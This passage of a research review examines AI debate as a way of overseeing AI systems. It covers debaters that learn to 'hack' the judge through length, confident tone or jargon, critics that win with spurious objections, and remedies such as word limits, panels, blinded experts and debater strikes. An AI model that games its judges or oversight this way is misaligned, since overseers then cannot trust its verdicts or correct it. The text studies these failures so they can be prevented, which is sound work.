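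More domain knowledge would protect a judge best against errors about the subject itself. A pharmacologist who learns more about painkillers will make fewer mistakes about them, but may remain just as impressed by a confident tone. A debater that has learned to exploit this can do so in debates about any drug.

Telling the critic to be honest didn't prevent hacking either. Kenton and colleagues instructed it to confirm right solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because it got more reward for winning. A critic told to make the strongest case against every solution ended up behaving the same way.

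Kenton and colleagues therefore think that "hacking the judge is probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. All three limits worked, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. However, a critic with so few words can't always explain a subtle error clearly. This drawback probably matters most for judges with little domain knowledge, since an expert may understand an objection from a single sentence when a newcomer would need a page.

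Debate training doesn't always reduce hacking. Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent research on easier mathematics problems, where the model's solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They note that the model in that research could already solve most of the problems and that its private reasoning was limited. In Kenton and colleagues' own early experiments, a critic that didn't learn during training was no better than no critic. A critic apparently has to keep adapting as the other side finds new weaknesses.

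A judge can also be too hard to persuade. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the answer key. It learned to classify solutions fairly well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's decisions were too inconsistent to learn from, or that the judge stuck too firmly to its first assessment. In either case, even a critic that knew the right answer would have had trouble persuading the judge. A judge with more domain knowledge might have recognised a good objection sooner, but nobody tested this.

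### Errors that only experts make

Both debaters can exploit some of a judge's weaknesses. If a judge prefers technical language, the honest debater can use it too, and the two effects may roughly cancel. Liu and colleagues altered only one side at a time, so their results don't show whether this happens. The effects are less likely to cancel when the debaters have different roles. In Kenton's early runs, the judge's preference for length helped the critic win almost every time.

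A mistaken belief usually favours one answer, so only the debater defending that answer can exploit it. Suppose most pharmacologists learned as students that a certain painkiller never affects the liver, but later research showed that it does. A debater who blames the new blood-pressure drug for the raised enzymes can rely on that belief, and the opponent has to overcome it. A layperson who had never heard of the painkiller would not start with that belief. Training on many experts' verdicts could teach a debater to exploit it.

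Experts' general tastes can have a similar effect. If judges shared the dislike of novelty that Boudreau and colleagues found among medical researchers, AI systems could learn in training to present their answers as the established view.

Knowledge can also make a mistaken verdict look well founded. Elasky and colleagues observed an AI judge reject a working program because of a real but irrelevant rule of Python. The judge supported its decision by working through an example twice, but the two versions contradicted each other and neither matched the program's actual output. Someone who knew no Python could not have made that error and might have accepted the debaters' agreement that the program worked. A debater in training could learn to provoke such false alarms, although the debaters in that experiment had not done so.

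Developers don't need to know the right answers to test whether length or jargon sways a judge. They can rewrite one side of a debate, as Liu and colleagues did, and see whether the verdicts change. A false belief that most pharmacologists share is much harder to find this way, because someone must first suspect it is false.

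## Can panels or a division of roles combine knowledge with impartiality?

A panel of pharmacologists would vote for a false belief that most pharmacologists share. Adding a statistician and a layperson, who probably never learned that belief, might change the result. Panels could combine one member's knowledge with another's lack of preconceptions, but they have brought only modest gains in experiments on AI debate. Another option is to have some people supply the knowledge and others decide, as courts do with expert witnesses and jurors. None of the AI debate experiments reviewed here has tried this with human experts.

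### Which mistakes a vote removes

If three judges each get 10% of questions wrong and the majority decides, how often the majority is wrong depends on how often the judges get the same questions wrong.

| Where the three judges make their mistakes | Majority wrong |
|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 2.8% |
| All on the same questions | 10% |
| Each on different questions | 0% |

In the first row, the majority is wrong only when at least two judges are wrong, which happens 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time. In the second row, the majority is no more accurate than a single judge. In the third, two correct judges always outvote the one who is wrong.

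The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, showed that a majority vote among independent judges becomes more accurate as the group grows if each judge is right more than half the time, and less accurate if each is right less than half the time.

The second row is the dangerous one for training AI systems, because a vote keeps the errors that judges share, and a debater can learn to exploit those. The vote removes only random errors, which a debater can't learn to exploit. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, draws the same distinction in its post on systematic human errors. Asking people more often can average out noise in their answers, but if they are systematically wrong about a question, the procedure has to ask a different one. Kenton and colleagues (2026) had one AI judge vote eight times on each exchange, which could reduce only the random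 part of its errors.

Equal votes can also waste an expert's knowledge. If an expert who is right 90% of the time sits with two novices who are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right only 79% of the time. The panel would do better to let the expert decide alone. The best weight for an independent judge who is right with probability p is:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

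The expert's weight is then 2.2 and each novice's is 0.4, so the two novices together can't overrule the expert. They could do so only if each were right more than 75% of the time.

Nobody knows p for a new question, so experimenters often weight votes by the judges' own confidence. This works only if judges who know more are also more confident. It can fail after training, which made Kassin and Fong's observers of police suspects more confident without making them more accurate.

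### People who vote or talk after a debate

Carro and colleagues tested small panels of non-experts on their questions about little-known technologies. Each person answered before and after reading a debate. In one condition, groups of two to four people then talked for 3 to 10 minutes, with a neutral coordinator, and answered again. In another, each person exchanged short messages with two AI systems, one assigned to each answer.

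| Arrangement | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI systems | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The voting figures are for simulated group decisions, and the others are for individuals. Carro and colleagues calculated the group decisions from answers that people had given separately, either in the single-judge condition or before the group discussions.

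Accuracy improved significantly between the first answer and the second under both voting methods (p = 0.028), but that test doesn't compare a panel with a single judge. Individuals in the two conditions that supplied the votes were right about 47% of the time before the debate and 61% after it. If three of them voted and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 46% of the time before the debate and 66% after. Majority voting moves accuracy further from 50%, so a gain of 13 points for individuals would become about 20 for groups.

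A better way to judge what voting adds is to compare the weighted vote's 65% accuracy with the 61% for individuals after the debate. The 72 group decisions are too few to establish a four-point difference. They also don't show that weighting by confidence helped, since the weighted vote got 47 decisions right and the simple majority got 45.

Discussion among people made almost no difference. Of the 127 people in those groups, 80 had the right answer before the discussion and 79 after it. The three-point rise after discussion with AI systems could easily be chance. The two AI systems argued for opposite answers, so the discussion may have worked more like a second debate than like advice from fellow jurors.

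A likely reason for the lack of benefit is that the group members had little to teach each other. They had all read the same debate, and none was an expert. A group with one physicist might have gained more from talking about fusion, or it might have deferred to the physicist when the physicist was wrong. Carro and colleagues did not test mixed groups.

### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues used AI panels of three or seven members and told each member to hold either the correct or the false general belief about the topic. In one version of each panel, the correct belief had a majority of one, and in the other, the false belief did. Accuracy was therefore likely to be near 50% unless the debate or the discussion changed some members' beliefs.

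When all three judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and had to agree on a verdict, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Most of the drop was in panels where the majority held the correct belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Without the requirement to agree, accuracy hardly changed (51.1% before the debate and 50.0% after the discussion). Voting improved accuracy slightly, but the gains could be due to chance.

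The judges tended to follow the majority. In the three-judge panels that didn't have to agree, 25.1% of judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8.2% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%. These panels had as many wrong majorities as right ones, so following the majority was not a reliable way to reach the correct answer. Minority judges with a correct belief also gave way more often than those with a false one (25.8% compared with 17.7%), even though they had been more confident.

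Discussion helped only the diverse panels of seven, whose accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). Panels of seven Claude judges went from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the diverse panels, judges in the minority changed their minds 27.8% of the time when their belief was false and 11.1% of the time when it was correct. Diverse panels of three also seemed to do better than uniform ones, but the difference was not significant.

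Carro and colleagues drew the members of their diverse panels from five different models and also gave them different demographic personas, so it isn't clear which kind of diversity caused the improvement. The mix of models seems the more likely cause, because some of these models had proved easier to talk out of a false belief than Claude Sonnet 4. Testing this would take one set of panels with different models and no personas, and another with different personas and a single model. Carro and colleagues also didn't try voting with diverse panels, although the arithmetic of shared errors suggests that diversity should matter most in voting.

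None of the methods was significantly more accurate with seven judges than with three. For a developer who relies on AI judges, the results favour separate votes over forced agreement, and give no reason to pay for seven copies of the same model rather than three.

### The case for juries

In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose juries as a remedy. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, they argue on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury is harder to exploit than one judge because its members make different errors. They also predict that a larger jury won't help if its members share the same bias, which is what happened with the panels of identical AI judges.

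The earlier example of a debater that searches for a claim the judge gets wrong shows how large the effect could be. In that example, a novice misjudged 1% of small claims and an expert 0.1%. If three novices vote, and each independently misjudges a random 1%, the debater needs a claim that at least two of them get wrong. Only about 0.03% of claims meet that condition.

| Judge | Chance of a usable error among 100 claims | Among 1,000 claims |
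|---|---|---|
| One novice | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| One expert | 10% | 63% |
| Three novices with independent errors | 3% | 26% |
| Three novices with the same errors | 63% | Nearly 100% |

Three novices would be harder to exploit than one expert who makes a tenth as many mistakes, but only if the novices' mistakes are independent, and people's mistakes rarely are. A jury of a thousand people who all think 91 is prime would still accept Alice's false count. Adding one person who knows the factors of 91 wouldn't help under a simple majority rule, because the others would outvote that person.

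Voudouris and colleagues leave open how far a jury can rely on its members' confidence, how diverse it should be, whether its members should talk to each other, and whether people and AI systems should serve together. Carro and colleagues' results are relevant to all four questions, but their debaters had to defend whatever statement they were given. A debater in training would look for questions on which the whole jury fails, a worst case that Voudouris and colleagues consider crucial. Nobody has yet reported training debaters against a human jury.

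UK AISI's Alignment Project lists similar questions among its open problems. *Cognitive Science*, the relevant part of the research agenda, asks whether training would improve if developers gave less weight to ratings made with low confidence, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The first change would discount a good judge's occasional guess, and the second would discount everything from a judge who is often sure and wrong. It also asks about pooling several raters' answers and letting raters talk before they answer.

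Giving judges more time may improve each verdict but leaves fewer verdicts for training. In theory, a judge should decide quickly on very easy questions and on very hard ones, where further thought is unlikely to help. It isn't known whether people do this when judging AI systems. UK AISI also wants to know whether people who receive advice from weaker AI systems tend to ignore it or follow it too closely. Either habit could cause problems when a lay judge relies on advisers who know more.

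### Expert witnesses and lay jurors

Courts that use juries already give expert knowledge and the power to decide to different people. An ordinary witness may usually report only what they saw or heard, while an expert witness may also offer an opinion, such as whether a drug caused an injury. In the adversarial system, each side normally hires its own experts, and lawyers for the other side question them. The jurors, who usually have no training in the subject, decide whom to believe.

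Experts and jurors need different safeguards against bias. Everyone knows who pays the expert, and the main protection against a slanted opinion is the opposing side's chance to expose it. Jurors have no opponent to correct them, so courts try to screen out biased people before the trial. In the United States, the judge or the lawyers question potential jurors about their connections and opinions, and the judge dismisses those who can't be fair. Each side may also strike a limited number without giving a reason, but may not strike anyone because of race or sex.

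The same division makes sense for AI systems because bias and lack of knowledge are separate problems. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgement and insufficient expertise for verification as two of the five bottlenecks in human supervision. If different people handled each problem, nobody would have to be both impartial and knowledgeable.

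This division of roles depends on jurors understanding the experts. In *Science in the Jury Box*, Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2011) showed 480 people from a jury pool a videotaped mock trial with evidence from mitochondrial DNA, which many people can share because it passes down the maternal line. Their understanding was moderately good overall, although some misunderstood terms or drew the wrong conclusions. Those who had taken more mathematics and science courses understood more, so background knowledge still mattered in a role designed for people without it.

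Jurors who can't follow an argument may judge the speaker instead. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) varied an expert's credentials and the difficulty of the testimony in a mock trial. Jurors found the expert with better credentials more persuasive when the testimony was hard to follow, but credentials made little difference when it was easy. Two copies of the same AI system have no credentials to compare, but a confident tone or technical vocabulary could sway a judge who can't follow their arguments.

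An AI debate with a lay judge is like a trial in which the debaters act as both lawyers and expert witnesses, but it lacks an expert whom neither side controls. US federal judges may appoint such experts, though they seldom do.

### Experts who act as ordinary voters

In competitive debating, by contrast, one person plays both roles. Under the judging manual of the World Universities Debating Championship, judges must decide as an "ordinary intelligent voter" would. This imagined voter follows the news and can understand a complicated argument, but has no specialist knowledge and no settled opinion on the motion. An economist judging a debate about interest rates therefore can't mark a team down for an error that only an economist would notice. Judges may still reject claims that contradict common knowledge or are wildly implausible.

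The rule makes competitions fairer because teams can't know which specialists will judge them, and because the other team, not the judge, is responsible for exposing mistakes. It also stops an expert judge from crediting a team with a good argument it never made.

The same rule could do harm in AI debate, which has a different purpose. A university debate rewards the team that argued better, whether or not its side was right, but a developer who uses verdicts to train an AI system wants the true answer to win. If a debater invents a side effect and the opponent misses it, a pharmacologist who is judging the debate and knows the claim is false would reward the debater for lying by ignoring it.

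How much harm the rule would do depends on the debaters. If both are highly capable, the opponent will usually expose the invented side effect, and little is lost if the pharmacologist stays silent. If the honest debater often misses important evidence, as Michael and colleagues found when they analysed wrong verdicts, the judge's own knowledge is more valuable. However, the rule would have kept the judge from rejecting a working program because of an irrelevant feature of Python that neither debater had mentioned.

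Experts may not be able to follow the rule anyway. People find it hard to imagine not knowing what they know, an effect psychologists call the curse of knowledge. A pharmacologist who tries to set aside a belief about a painkiller might still find the argument against it unconvincing.

A developer could keep the useful part of the rule by asking the pharmacologist for two verdicts, first on who won on the arguments alone, and then on who is right given everything the pharmacologist knows. If the verdicts differed, the pharmacologist would have to name the fact responsible, and the debaters could argue about it. Neither this nor the voter rule has been tested in AI debate, but the change would need only a second question and one more round.

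### Experts who don't know which side they help

Experts can also supply knowledge without deciding the debate. A lay judge can follow the whole exchange and ask experts about individual claims. The experts don't learn which debater made each claim or which answer it supports.

Research on court experts suggests that experts may be less impartial when they think they are working for one side. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess offenders' risk from the same case files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores. The experts had similar training and the same evidence, so their supposed employer must have influenced how they read it.

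In the blood-pressure drug dispute, the debater who says the drug is safe might claim that the painkiller often triples liver enzymes at the dose the patients took. The developer would send a pharmacologist only this claim from the debate, mixed in with claims from other debates. The pharmacologist would answer with the probability that the claim is true and a short reason. The debaters would then comment on the answer, and the lay judge would decide how much it matters.

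Experts who don't know which side a claim helps won't be tempted to favor that side, but they may still be mistaken about the claim itself. If pharmacologists were wrongly taught that the painkiller never affects the liver, they will reject the claim whether or not they know whom it helps. The developer could reduce this risk by sending the claim to people with different training, such as a liver specialist and a toxicologist, for the same reason that diverse juries are better than uniform ones.

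In the closest experiment, described in *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, the forum post about invented continents, the expert was an AI fact-checker. It misled judges by wrongly rejecting some claims and by confirming others that were true but irrelevant. Letting the debaters respond would address both problems, though this fix is also untested. An honest debater could point out that the fact-checker had misread a claim, or that an opponent's true statement was irrelevant.

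Blinding reduces accuracy, because some claims make sense only in context. "The rise was harmless" might be true for healthy adults and false for the patients in this trial. A pharmacologist who sees the claim alone can't know which group the debater meant. The debaters would have to agree on a wording that includes the dose, the patients and the size of the rise, but that much detail might reveal what the dispute is about.

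The arrangement also depends on experts paying attention to every claim. UK AISI points out that people who audit the work of AI systems find it hard to stay alert for rare failures when nearly everything they see is fine. Debaters trained to win would probably make mostly true claims, so experts checking them could have the same difficulty. A developer could mix in claims already known to be false, which would keep the experts alert and measure how often each one errs.

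Doubly-efficient debate could keep the work manageable, since in its simplest version the judge checks only one step of each argument. But the theory assumes that one source of human judgement answers every question. It includes no separate lay judge who might misunderstand an expert's answer, so it can't show how reliable a combination of the two would be.

### Choosing and training judges

Many AI debate experiments have selected their judges, but few have tested whether selecting them improves judging. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues compared the judges they chose with those they turned away. Careful selection doesn't guarantee that debate will help. Parrish and colleagues kept only the better half of their judges for the two-turn study and still found no benefit from debate.

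The evidence on training has the same gap. Liu and colleagues gave all their judges a comprehension check and a practice debate with immediate feedback, and the manipulated styles still shifted verdicts. Because every judge practised, it is unclear whether the shift would have been larger without practice. These judges also had much less practice than Michael and colleagues' participants, who had months of it, but even the judges in that study were sometimes confidently wrong.

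Liu and colleagues list remedies that earlier researchers have proposed for biased judgement, including checklists, explicit decision criteria and training. They also note that trained court judges still show anchoring and hindsight bias, so professional experience alone is not a remedy. No controlled study has tested any of these remedies in AI debate.

A checklist could at least target known mistakes, such as the overlooked arguments and hasty decisions that Michael and colleagues found behind many wrong verdicts. It could require judges to write down each side's strongest unanswered point before deciding, and to hear a reply after changing their mind. Following these steps requires no domain knowledge, but they wouldn't help a layperson who copies down the right point without seeing why it matters.

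A drawback of explicit criteria is that they give debaters a fixed target during training. If judges give credit for every objection that a debater answers, a system could learn to raise weak objections against itself and answer them. Developers would need to check periodically whether high scores on the criteria still correspond to correct answers.

### Letting debaters challenge the judge

UK AISI proposes letting a debater strike some of the judge's answers, much as US courts let each side strike a few jurors. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may overrule the human answer to some questions, provided they make up no more than a small, fixed share of all the questions a person might face. Alice can then win only with an argument that would hold even if people answered that share of questions wrongly.

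In the dispute about primes below 100, Bob could use this right to correct a judge who thinks 91 is prime. With a limit of 1%, he can overrule one answer in a hundred, so Alice can no longer win by counting an extra prime. But a dishonest Bob could use the same right against a true count by insisting that 97 isn't prime. Alice's count depends on every number, so one false answer defeats it. An argument that rests on a hundred independent pieces of evidence would survive the loss of one. The proposal thus protects against false conclusions but gives up some true ones, as the stability condition does in prover-estimator debate.

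The main difficulty is deciding which set of questions the 1% refers to. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but trained debaters can still steer them towards those questions. A reader of the post adds that any one topic is a tiny part of all possible questions, so if Bob chooses what to overrule after he hears the topic, he could reject every answer that bears on it. UK AISI presents the idea as a partial solution, and it is still theoretical.

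### Recording what judges believed

Researchers already record judges' opinions before a debate, as Carro and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues did, but they use the answers to analyse the results. A developer could also use them to correct the verdicts. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives the weight that a judge found in the debate:

likelihood ratio = posterior odds / prior odds

In the earlier drug example, the neutral layperson should end up 90% confident that the drug is safe and the convinced layperson only 50%, but both should multiply their odds by nine. If some belief bias leaves the convinced layperson at only 25%, they have still multiplied their odds by three, which counts in favour of "safe". A vote based on final opinions would count that judge against "safe".

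This correction would let a developer keep experts who have opinions instead of replacing them with people who have none. But it would also discard whatever the experts' opinions got right. An engineer who starts at 81% because most cables are sound has useful information, and dividing by the prior odds removes it. The developer could add it back by using past cases to set one starting probability for everyone, but only in fields that have records of such cases.

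The method needs judges to report honest probabilities at both stages. Carro and colleagues' scale would have to be changed, because it asks judges to rate their confidence in their chosen answer from 0 to 100, and zero means they have no confidence in it, not that they are certain it is wrong. Judges who knew about the correction could also manipulate it by understating their initial leaning. No AI debate experiment has tried adjusting verdicts this way.

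Recorded beliefs could also help with selecting judges. Under *Irvin v. Dowd*, jurors must be able to set their opinions aside, and a developer could test candidates for this ability using debates with known answers. The developer would keep those who often change their minds when they start out wrong and seldom when they start out right. This would take many debates per candidate. Among Carro and colleagues' judges, about a third of those who started with a wrong answer corrected it. If a candidate did so in 10 of 30 debates where they started out wrong, the true rate could still be anywhere from about 17% to 53%, and collecting those 30 would take roughly 60 debates if the candidate started out wrong half the time.
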